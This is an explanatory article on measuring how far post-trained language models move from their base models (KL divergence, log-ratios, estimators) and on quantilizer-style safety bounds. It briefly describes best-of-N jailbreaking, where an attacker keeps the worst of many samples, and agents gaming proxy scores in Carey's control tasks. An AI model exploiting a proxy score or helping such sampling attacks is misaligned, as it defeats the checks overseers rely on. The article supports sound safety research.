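# Measuring how far a post-trained language model has moved from its pretrained base

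## What does it mean to say that a model has moved from its base?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, which produces the base model. Post-training is all later training, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, a reasoner that works through problems, or an agent that calls tools.

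Researchers have several measures of how far post-training has moved a model. These matter to safety partly because of an argument that agents called quantilizers cannot make bad outcomes much more likely than a trusted distribution already does. Whether any of these measures could support a similar claim about a post-trained model depends on what it counts.

### The stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, established the familiar form of post-training. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people preferred, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. Using human preferences in this way is called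 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Pipelines have since grown longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one from end to end, for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens then concentrated on maths, code and question answering, and a third stage extended the length of text the model could handle. The model after these three stages is Olmo 3 Base. The assistant and reasoning versions then went through SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks outputs such as a maths answer.

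The boundary between the phases is blurry. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 already included instructions with responses and written-out reasoning, because a trial mix with that material averaged 50.7 on the team's base-model benchmarks, compared with 48.8 for a mix of the same size without it. Any distance from this base model is therefore measured from a network already trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text.

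### The probability of a response, and the log-ratio

A post-trained model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called a policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out how it generates text. At each step the model reads the question and the response so far and selects one next token. That token joins the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or runs out of budget. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

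$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\times\pi(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\dots\times\pi(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

For all but very short responses, this product is tiny, so people work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. SFT raises this sum for each example response, as the formula in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) shows.

The base model also gives a probability to the same response. The density ratio is the policy's probability divided by the base model's, and the log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the density ratio. Since both probabilities are products over the same tokens, the log-ratio of the response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

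For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France and get a response of three tokens: the word "Paris", a full stop and the end marker. The sum below uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Policy | Base model | Density ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.099 |
| full stop | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| end marker | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 2.079 |
| whole response | 0.432 | 0.0225 | 19.2 | 2.955 |

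The policy is about 19 times as likely as the base model to give this response. Most of the difference comes from the end marker, because the imagined base model tends to keep writing, perhaps with another quiz question, where the policy stops. The log-ratio is negative at the full stop because the policy gives that token less probability than the base model does. Log-ratios are measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is a factor of e, or about 2.72.

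Training code computes the same thing. In the implementation in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates a response, both models compute a log-probability for each token, and the program sums these for each model and subtracts one total from the other.

### Four families of measure

All the common measures of movement use the log-ratio or some part of it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. A response with a log-ratio of 2.955 is one sample for estimating that average, and some ways of estimating the average are better than others.

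Token comparisons show where in a response the two models differ. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of RLVR, generates the response with the reinforcement-learned model and compares the two models' next-token distributions at each position. In the France example, this comparison would single out the end marker.

A third family of measures keeps only the base model's log-probability for the policy's response. In the example, this is the logarithm of 0.0225, or −3.79. It is easier to interpret alongside the policy's own log-probability, because a low value can mean either that the policy has moved or that the response is long or hard to predict. If the response is long or hard to predict, the policy's log-probability would be low too.

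The fourth family concerns the density ratio of particular outputs, especially the worst-case ratio, which is the largest over all possible outputs, including those nobody has sampled. The quantilizer argument depends on this worst-case ratio, which can be enormous even when an average is small.

### KL in two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes, the definition is

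$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The outcomes can be whole responses or, at a single position, the tokens of the vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary at the first position of the example held only three tokens, "Paris", "The" and "What", and that the policy gave them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 where the base model gave 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The KL of the policy from the base model is then

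$$0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.30}+0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.20}+0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.50}\approx 0.85\ \text{nats}$$

Swapping the models gives about 1.46 nats. The two results differ because each direction weights tokens by their probability under the model named first. The base model gave "What" a probability of 0.50, but the policy gives it only 0.02. The second direction weights this drop by 0.50, while the first weights it by 0.02, so the drop has little effect on the first result.

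RLHF uses the first direction, often called "reverse KL". It is the most common penalty in RLHF, according to Lambert. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) analyses a form of RLHF in which training maximises the expected reward minus a coefficient β times KL(policy‖pretrained model). This amounts to subtracting β times the log-ratio of each response from its reward. The penalty is large when the policy puts probability where the reference model puts little, and much smaller when the policy stops writing things that the reference model would write.

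SFT corresponds to the other direction, KL(target‖policy), but with the training examples as the target. The plain SFT objective does not include the base model.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often has no KL penalty either. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and that this is unnecessary when a rule-based checker scores the answers. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation the reference model would use. Ettinger and colleagues also left it out of Olmo 3 and report that this did not destabilise training. Training does not explicitly limit KL in models made this way, so it has to be measured afterwards.

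Not all studies that measure movement follow the RLHF convention. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports both KL(base‖policy) on text from the base model and KL(policy‖base) on text from the policy. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which KL(initial‖trained) tracked how much a model had forgotten of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96.

*Sparse but Critical* avoids the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. It is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. In the three-token vocabulary, it is 0.23. Because of the ceiling, however, a token that has become a thousand times likelier can look almost the same as one that has become a million times likelier.

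Unqualified, "KL" means the divergence of the policy from the base model, over whole responses, in nats.

### Per token and per response

Log-ratios add up along a response, so the KL over whole responses equals the sum of the KLs at each position, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. Many publications divide this total by the number of tokens. The per-token figure is convenient for comparing training runs but easy to misread.

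Even a rate as small as 0.02 nats a token adds up to 4 nats over a 200-token response, which makes the typical response, by geometric mean, about 55 times as probable under the policy as under the base model. Over 10,000 tokens, the same rate gives 200 nats, a factor of roughly 10 to the power 87. Responses of that length are ordinary for reasoning models. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used a limit of 16,000 tokens to train the variant of Olmo 3 that learns reasoning directly from the base model, and a limit of 32,000 to evaluate it.

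A per-token figure is therefore hard to interpret without the length. It also doesn't show how the movement is spread across positions. A slight preference at every position and a sharp disagreement between the models at two positions are different kinds of change, but either could produce four nats over 200 tokens.

### Which model is the reference?

Distance is measured from a reference model, which is often not the base model. Korbak and colleagues define the penalty relative to the pretrained model, but Lambert notes that in practice the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run.

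A KL measured from the start of reinforcement learning leaves out any change made in earlier stages of post-training, and how much it leaves out depends on the pipeline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces three such stages for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model: SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, then a second SFT stage on about 2.2 million examples, then DPO on roughly 260,000 preference pairs. The "RL-Zero" models in the same family apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so for them the KL from the start of reinforcement learning is also the KL from the base.

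For any single response, the log-ratio between the final model and the base is the sum of the log-ratios across the stages. The stages' KLs do not add up to the full distance in the same way, because each one averages over responses from a different model. Measuring the distance from the base therefore requires scoring the final model's responses with the base model.

### Which prompt does the base model get?

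The input format complicates scoring those responses. A post-trained model takes its input in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant should start. Base models typically were not trained on those tokens.

Ettinger and colleagues deliberately removed the chat template and its markers from Olmo 3's midtraining and left the markers to SFT. They had run small midtraining trials on instruction data with and without the markers. The model trained with the markers scattered them through its output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer parse the answers. A model trained with the same template written in ordinary text scored 46.02.

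Some base models are pretrained on data that includes the chat format, or something near it. The pretraining data for PLaMo 2 already used the model's chat separator, according to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025). Because base models differ in this way, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a chat template with special tokens for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a plain-text description of a conversation for the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which has no pretrained chat tokens.

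The choice of prompt format can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks, changing only the prompt format. The average score was 38.2 with the bare question, 26.5 with Qwen's chat template, 23.8 with four worked examples before the question, and 0.0 with the plain-text template made for DeepSeek's R1 models. Llama and DeepSeek base models, however, answered questions more readily with the R1 template than with no template. These scores measure accuracy, not distance, but a model whose score varies from 0 to 38 must be giving very different probabilities to the same answers. The base model's term in every log-ratio therefore changes with the prompt format, even though its weights stay the same.

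One option is to give both models the same string, including the chat markers. The log-ratio then compares two probabilities for the same continuation of the same text, so the points above about adding up still hold. But some of the measured distance will come from the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers. The alternative is to give each model a format that suits it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does this by giving the base model two worked question-and-answer pairs and the post-trained model a chat template. This is fairer to the base model, but the measured distance then reflects a change of prompt as well as the change of weights. The worked examples also show the base model the expected style of answer, which may hide some of the effect of post-training.

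*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared a small post-trained Qwen3 model with its base version. The base model produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so it was given plain prompts while the post-trained model was given chat prompts. On introspective questions, the word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and 34% of the post-trained model's. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown how much of this gap comes from post-training and how much from the template. A cleaner test would give the base model worked examples in a matching format, but nobody had yet run it.

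## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and which distance does it depend on?

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in 2015 as an alternative to maximisers, which always choose the action with the highest expected score. Maximisers can go badly wrong when the score leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent built to make money on the stock market whose score doesn't depend on whether it causes a crash.

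A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions, a proxy score that imperfectly measures what the operators want, and a fraction q. The trusted distribution might consist of the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the trusted probability, and samples from them in proportion to their trusted probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions the trusted distribution could produce.

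For a language model, an action could be a whole response and the trusted distribution could be the base model, though it may not deserve that trust.

### Why the bound is 1/q

The exact definition appears in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Let D(a) be the trusted probability of an action and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Above the cut-off, Q(a) = D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the retained probabilities add up to one. Below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0. One action may straddle the cut-off, and it gets whatever probability remains, which is at most D(a)/q. So for every action

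$$Q(a)\le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now suppose that each action also has a hidden cost c(a), which the proxy score misses and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. The derivation doesn't depend on what the cost is, so the operators don't need to know it. The bound also holds for any proxy score, even one chosen maliciously.

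If q = 0.01 and the trusted distribution leads to a disaster with a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer's probability of disaster is at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1% by proxy score, and it is zero if none are.

The bound is a multiple of the probability under the trusted distribution, so it is useful only when harm is rare under that distribution. If a disaster has a trusted probability of one in fifty and the multiple is 100, the upper limit is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

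A q-quantilizer also gets the highest expected proxy score possible for the risk it takes. Suppose an agent may choose any distribution over actions that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. To maximise the expected proxy score, the agent should give the highest-scoring action as much probability as this cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which produces a q-quantilizer.

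### Why the guarantee depends on a maximum

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its objective once people optimise for the measure. *Another view of quantilizers* applies this idea to a proxy that does not overestimate the true objective by much on average over the trusted distribution. A small average overestimate still allows large ones on rare actions. For example, if the average is one point, an action with a trusted probability of one in a million could be scored a million points too high, and a maximiser might choose that action.

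Carey turns this into a theorem about arbitrary strategies. An action's true value is its proxy score U(a) plus a hidden part I(a), which can be positive or negative. We know only that the average of I(a) under the trusted distribution is at least −k, so k is the largest average hidden loss that distribution could have. The theorem is about the performance a strategy can guarantee for every hidden part that meets this condition.

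Consider first the case where the hidden part is never positive. A q-quantilizer then has a true value of at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

For any other strategy S, the corresponding fraction is the smallest value of trusted probability over strategy probability:

$$q_S=\min_{a}\frac{D(a)}{S(a)}$$

taken over the actions that S can choose. The guarantee for S is no better than the guarantee for a quantilizer with q = q_S. To prove this, Carey puts the entire hidden loss on the action a* where the minimum occurs, with I(a*) = −k/D(a*) and zero everywhere else. The trusted distribution takes that action with probability D(a*), so its average hidden loss is exactly k, as the condition allows. Under S the average hidden loss is

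$$S(a^*)\times\frac{k}{D(a^*)}=\frac{k}{q_S}$$

The inverse of q_S is the largest value of S(a)/D(a), which is the worst-case ratio when S is a post-trained policy and D is the base model. A quantilizer-style argument about the policy has to bound this ratio, because any response could have an unknown cost.

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a policy makes a harmful response far more likely. For example, a policy might copy the base model except that, with a probability of one in a thousand, it gives a particular response to which the base model assigned a probability of 10⁻¹². Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02 nats, but the worst-case probability ratio is a billion. If that response is the only harmful one, the policy's expected harm is also a billion times the base model's.

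Other measures fall between these two. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) defines the worst-case ratio for each prompt and, separately, a coverage coefficient based on the average density ratio over the policy's own responses. The average ratio in this example is about a million. Averaging before taking the logarithm lets the rare response noticeably raise the measure, but the average is still a thousand times smaller than the maximum ratio.

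If the strategy can take an action to which the trusted distribution gives zero probability, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. This should not happen with an untruncated base model, which in principle gives every token some probability, but the ratio can still be very large. Carey points out that deterministic strategies have the same problem. An agent that always gives the same response has a ratio of one over that response's trusted probability. In the earlier France example, always answering "Paris" followed by a full stop would give a ratio of 1/0.0225, or about 44. For a response with a base log-probability of −200, the ratio would be about 10⁸⁷, even if it were the base model's most probable response. The guarantee therefore does not cover agents that pick the single best action on a weighted sum of proxy score and imitation score. Carey notes this for the limit in which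 every action's trusted probability approaches zero.

### When hidden gains break the guarantee

The argument above assumed that the hidden part is never positive. If hidden gains are possible but never exceed c, the guarantee becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

The extra term accounts for hidden gains that cancel out hidden losses in the average. Suppose that half of the trusted distribution's actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. The average is zero, so k = 0 and the distribution looks harmless. But if the losing half scores higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer will pick only from that half and lose 1,000 every time, which is also the figure the formula gives. MIRI's announcement also mentions that quantilizers do poorly when "ordinary" actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

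With no upper limit on hidden gains, the quantilizer loses its advantage. Carey considers two such cases:

- If hidden losses cannot exceed c but gains have no limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation. The optimiser gets at least the maximum proxy score minus c, and the imitator gets at least the trusted distribution's average proxy score minus k. A quantilizer never takes actions below its cut-off, so large gains there could balance a loss of c on everything it does take.
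- If neither gains nor losses have a limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any departure from the trusted distribution makes some action more likely and another less likely. A huge loss on the former and a huge gain on the latter can cancel under the trusted distribution but not under the new strategy.

These cases concern overall performance. Bounding only the probability of a particular kind of disaster does not require the condition on gains. The cost is then one if the disaster happens and zero otherwise, so it cannot be negative and the simple 1/q bound applies. The quantilizer could still give up a large unrecorded benefit.

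### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a proxy score that an agent could exploit. He used 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. He trained networks to imitate either all the recordings or only those with the highest proxy scores, and compared them with reinforcement learning agents that optimised the proxy directly.

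| Task | Proxy score | True score | What the optimiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | position to the right | minus one for each time step | stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | somewhat worse |
| Hopper-RR | average forward lean | time plus distance forward | leaned forward and fell over | much better at q = 0.01, similar at larger q |
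| Video Pinball-RR | game score | game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers | somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the optimisers on the true score in all three tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is false for the imitation baseline in two of them.

In theory, Video Pinball should suit quantilizers best, because it is the only task where the hidden part has an upper limit (it is a penalty, so it is at most zero). In practice, smaller values of q did not clearly raise even the proxy score there. One reason may be that the experiments did not test exact quantilizers. As Carey notes, the networks learned to approximate the top fraction of the trusted distribution from samples alone. With q = 0.01, only about four of the 380 pinball recordings would remain to learn from. The mathematical bound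 applies to the distribution Q itself, and a network that approximates Q can put probability where Q has none.

### From single responses to behaviours

Safety claims are usually about kinds of behaviour, such as inserting a security flaw into code, which many different responses could display. The behaviour-level ratio is the policy's probability of the behaviour divided by the base model's. If B is the set of responses that display it, π the policy, π₀ the base model and M the worst-case ratio, then

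$$\pi(B)=\sum_{y\in B}\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\pi_0(y)\;\le\;M\,\pi_0(B)$$

So no behaviour can have a ratio above M. The ratio for a behaviour B is the average of the density ratios of the responses in B, weighted by how often the base model gives each one.

A behaviour's density ratio can be far smaller than M. In the France example, the whole response had a density ratio of 19.2, but starting with "Paris" has a ratio of only 3. The difference would be more extreme if a base model always declined a request, in a thousand equally likely wordings, and the policy always declined in the same one of them. The policy would make that wording a thousand times as likely without making declining any more common.

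A worst-case ratio over responses can therefore be stricter than a safety argument needs. If the hidden cost depended only on which of several known behaviours occurred, the largest of their behaviour-level ratios would be enough to bound the expected cost. But someone would have to list the behaviours in advance and be right that every response within each one has the same cost. A low ratio for one behaviour doesn't show that the ratio is low for a behaviour missing from the list.

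In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove a similar bound for every possible set of unsafe responses, without having to choose one distribution to trust. The bound compares their algorithm's output with the s safest of k models, and nobody has to know which those are. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random and generates a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

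The chance that a given round outputs a particular response is the average of the s smallest probabilities. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that, so the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With five models, three of which have an average risk of one in a million, and R = 100, the risk is at most one in ten thousand, the same as for the 0.01-quantilizer above.

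However, the algorithm may often abstain. If each round has a 1% chance of accepting a response, 100 rounds will all fail about 37% of the time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, which is a serious limitation for long responses. As with a quantilizer, the bound does not help if all the models it relies on are unsafe.

### Best-of-n sampling

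A practical quantilizer could draw m responses from the trusted model, keep the top qm by proxy score, and pick one of those at random. Each draw has at most a 1/(qm) chance of being the final choice. There are m draws, so a response with trusted probability D(y) is chosen with probability at most m × D(y)/(qm) = D(y)/q, which is the same cap as for the ideal quantilizer.

If m = 1/q, only one response remains after the cut. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The worst-case ratio of best-of-n is at most n, because a response can only win if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times its trusted probability.

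The bound holds no matter which score is used. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, also study best-of-N "jailbreaking", in which an attacker keeps the worst of N responses. This raises the probability of a harmful response by at most a factor of N, which gives little protection if the attacker can easily draw many samples. If each response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, an attacker who draws 10,000 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

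Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n outputs y with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

The first term is the probability that all n draws score no higher than y, and the second is the probability that they all score lower than y. The difference is the probability that y is the best draw.

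When every response has a vanishingly small probability, this simplifies. Let u be the response's reward quantile, so that u = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1%. As Balashankar and colleagues note, the best-of-n probability is proportional to the trusted probability times u to the power n − 1. Making the probabilities add up to one gives a density ratio of n uⁿ⁻¹, which rises to n at the very top. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses:

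$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is in general only an upper bound on the true KL, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, and the true KL approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases.

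The error comes from drawing the same response more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true KL is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that bound is about 0.02 nats, so the formula is nearly exact. Long responses usually have probabilities this low, but short factual answers often don't. Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the KL from the base model's probability of the selected response. Their estimate is never larger than the formula, and it closely followed the true KL in their numerical examples.

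KL is a poor measure of the guarantee, as a comparison of best-of-100 with a 0.01-quantilizer shows. When individual responses are very improbable, both have a worst-case density ratio of 100, so both have the same bound on an unknown cost. The quantilizer's density ratio is 100 for everything it can choose, so its KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 has a KL of only 3.6 nats, because about 37% of its choices come from below the top 1%, where its density ratio is lower.

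### Repeated decisions

All of these bounds apply to a single decision. If an agent makes m decisions and applies a q-quantilizer to each, a particular sequence of choices can become up to (1/q)ᵐ times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

Suppose a disaster requires the same one-in-a-hundred choice at each of three steps. If the trusted distribution makes these choices independently, the probability of disaster is one in a million. Using a separate 0.1-quantilizer at each step could raise the probability of each choice to one in ten, and the probability of disaster to one in a thousand. A single 0.1-quantilizer that selects the whole three-step plan as one action would keep the probability of disaster to at most one in 100,000.

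The compounding matters only for harms that depend on a combination of choices. If each decision causes separate harm, the total expected harm still grows by at most a factor of 1/q. For example, if each of 1,000 decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster under the trusted distribution, the expected number of disasters is 0.001. Applying a 0.01-quantilizer to every decision raises this to at most 0.1, a factor of 100.

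*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are separate in this way. A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step. The unknown cost becomes an unknown penalty in the reward, and an efficient algorithm can find the best policy. The assumption excludes plans whose steps are harmless individually but harmful together, and an agent writing a program over many sessions could carry out such a plan.

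Anyone who claims a ratio for a language model therefore has to state what counts as one decision, because the caps multiply across decisions. A cap of 1.1 on each token's ratio would permit a ratio of about 10⁴¹ for a response of 1,000 tokens, and a cap of 2 on each response would permit about 10¹⁵ over an agent's session of 50 responses. Kalai and colleagues say their own method has the same limitation, since its bounds apply per prompt and information leakage can accumulate over repeated calls.

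### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with a short output?

One could object that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. If that were true, quantilization would add nothing to the older idea of restricting an AI's communication with the world, which many safety researchers consider inadequate.

The case for equivalence has two parts. An optimiser with n bits can specify about 2ⁿ strategies. If the trusted distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, each of these has a trusted probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ will choose a strategy that scores at least as well. In the other direction, about one in 2ⁿ strategies in a long list sampled from the trusted distribution will be in the top 2⁻ⁿ by proxy score. The optimiser can specify one of these by its position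 in the list, which takes about n bits.

Both halves compare proxy scores, but the guarantee is about hidden cost. Suppose an optimiser has 7 bits, so it can send any of 128 messages. One of them triggers something dangerous, and a person in the optimiser's place would send it only once in a billion occasions. If the optimiser always sends that message, its density ratio is a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer would send it at most once in ten million occasions.

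The optimiser has the guarantee if its bits can only select from a fresh list of 2ⁿ strategies drawn from the trusted distribution. But this is best-of-2ⁿ sampling, and the protection comes from the list. The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio, so a constant of 20 bits would turn a factor of 100 into about 100 million.

A limit on the ratio implies a limit on bits, but a limit on bits does not imply a limit on the ratio. Kalai and colleagues show that their bound of R on the risk limits the information a response can leak to log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 6.7 bits for R = 100. The objection is strongest when the trusted distribution is little more than a random choice among short programs, since dangerous strategies with short descriptions would then already be fairly probable. A quantilizer over such a distribution could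 be dangerous even while keeping to its 1/q bound.

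## How is KL from the starting model estimated, and what values have been reported?

KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. The worst-case ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's is much harder to estimate, because no batch is sure to include the response with the largest ratio. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on that worst-case ratio, so KL can't provide it.

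Calculating KL exactly would require summing a term for every response the policy could give, and there are infinitely many. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, do not expect an efficient exact method to exist for neural language models. Researchers instead estimate KL from responses sampled for a set of prompts.

### Three estimators

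Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses how to turn the two models' probabilities for these samples into an estimate. Researchers now call his three estimators k1, k2 and k3. If ℓ is the log-ratio of a sample, they are

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell$$

The sample can be a whole response or a single token. The term $e^{-\ell}$ is the base model's probability of the sample divided by the policy's.

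The estimator k1 is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, because KL is defined as the average of ℓ. However, a single value of k1 is negative whenever the base model gives the sample more probability than the policy does. A small batch can contain enough of these values to make the estimate negative, although the true KL never is. This can be a problem for RLHF code that relies on KL being non-negative.

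k2 is a square, so it can't be negative, but it is biased. Schulman used it in his own code and considers it a good estimator despite the bias.

k3 is never negative and also unbiased. To see why it is unbiased, multiply each response's upside-down ratio by the policy's probability of that response. The result is the base model's probability of the response, and these add up to 1 over all responses. The term $e^{-\ell}-1$ therefore averages zero, and adding it to k1 leaves the average unchanged. The sum can't be negative because $e^{-\ell}$ is always at least $1-\ell$.

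The table applies the three estimators to the three-token vocabulary from the France example, where the exact KL was 0.85 nats.

| Token drawn | Policy | Base model | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| "The" | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| "What" | 0.02 | 0.50 | −3.22 | 5.18 | 20.78 |
| average over draws | | | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| standard deviation | | | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.85 |

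k1 is negative on one draw in ten. k2 is a fifth too low on average. k3 is correct on average, but almost half of that average comes from "What", which the policy picks only one time in fifty. A batch of 20 draws has about a two-in-three chance of missing "What", and k3 then averages about 0.44, roughly half the true value.

k3 works much better when the two models are close. If every ℓ is near zero, k3 is approximately ℓ²/2, so each sample contributes a small positive amount, while k1 scatters on both sides of zero. Amini and colleagues prove that adding some multiple of $e^{-\ell}-1$ to k1 reduces its variance, but the best multiple depends on the two models. Schulman set it to 1 for convenience, and with that choice the variance can be higher than k1's.

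PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, notes that k3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy whose probabilities it uses. On any other text, such as a fixed set of reference answers, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates KL in either direction. The same problem arises if the sampler discards unlikely tokens while the scoring code uses the policy's full probabilities.

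### Summing over the vocabulary

Amini and colleagues propose a way to reduce the variance without k3's problem. They still draw responses from the policy, but at each position they use both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, not just for the token drawn. This gives the exact KL at that position, given the preceding text. They add these values to estimate the KL for the whole response.

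In the three-token example, this calculation gives 0.85 every time. Over a longer response, some sampling error remains because the text before each position is still randomly sampled. Amini and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than k1's, as long as both variances are finite. Its estimates can't be negative, since every term is an exact KL. Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellisation.

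They tested it on GPT-2. The reference model was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews from the IMDB website, and the policy was the same model after DPO training towards positive reviews. They took the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 continuations of each. These were the results with one response per prompt:

| Estimator | Mean KL, nats | Standard deviation |
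|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3, on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| exact sum at each position | 6.76 | 0.11 |

k1 would need about twice as many samples to match the precision of the exact sums. The mean for k3 should also be 6.76, and Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. The large spread comes from occasional negative reviews, which had a high probability under the reference model and have a very low one under the policy. As in the three-token example, a finite sample that misses the rarest of these would also come out too low.

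This result applies to k3 computed from the probability of a whole response, whereas the PyTorch function computes it for each token. For example, if a 100-token response has a log-ratio of −10, spread evenly over its tokens, k3 is about 22,000 for the whole response but about 0.5 when computed for each token and summed. Both versions are unbiased, but the whole-response version would need a huge number of samples to give a stable average.

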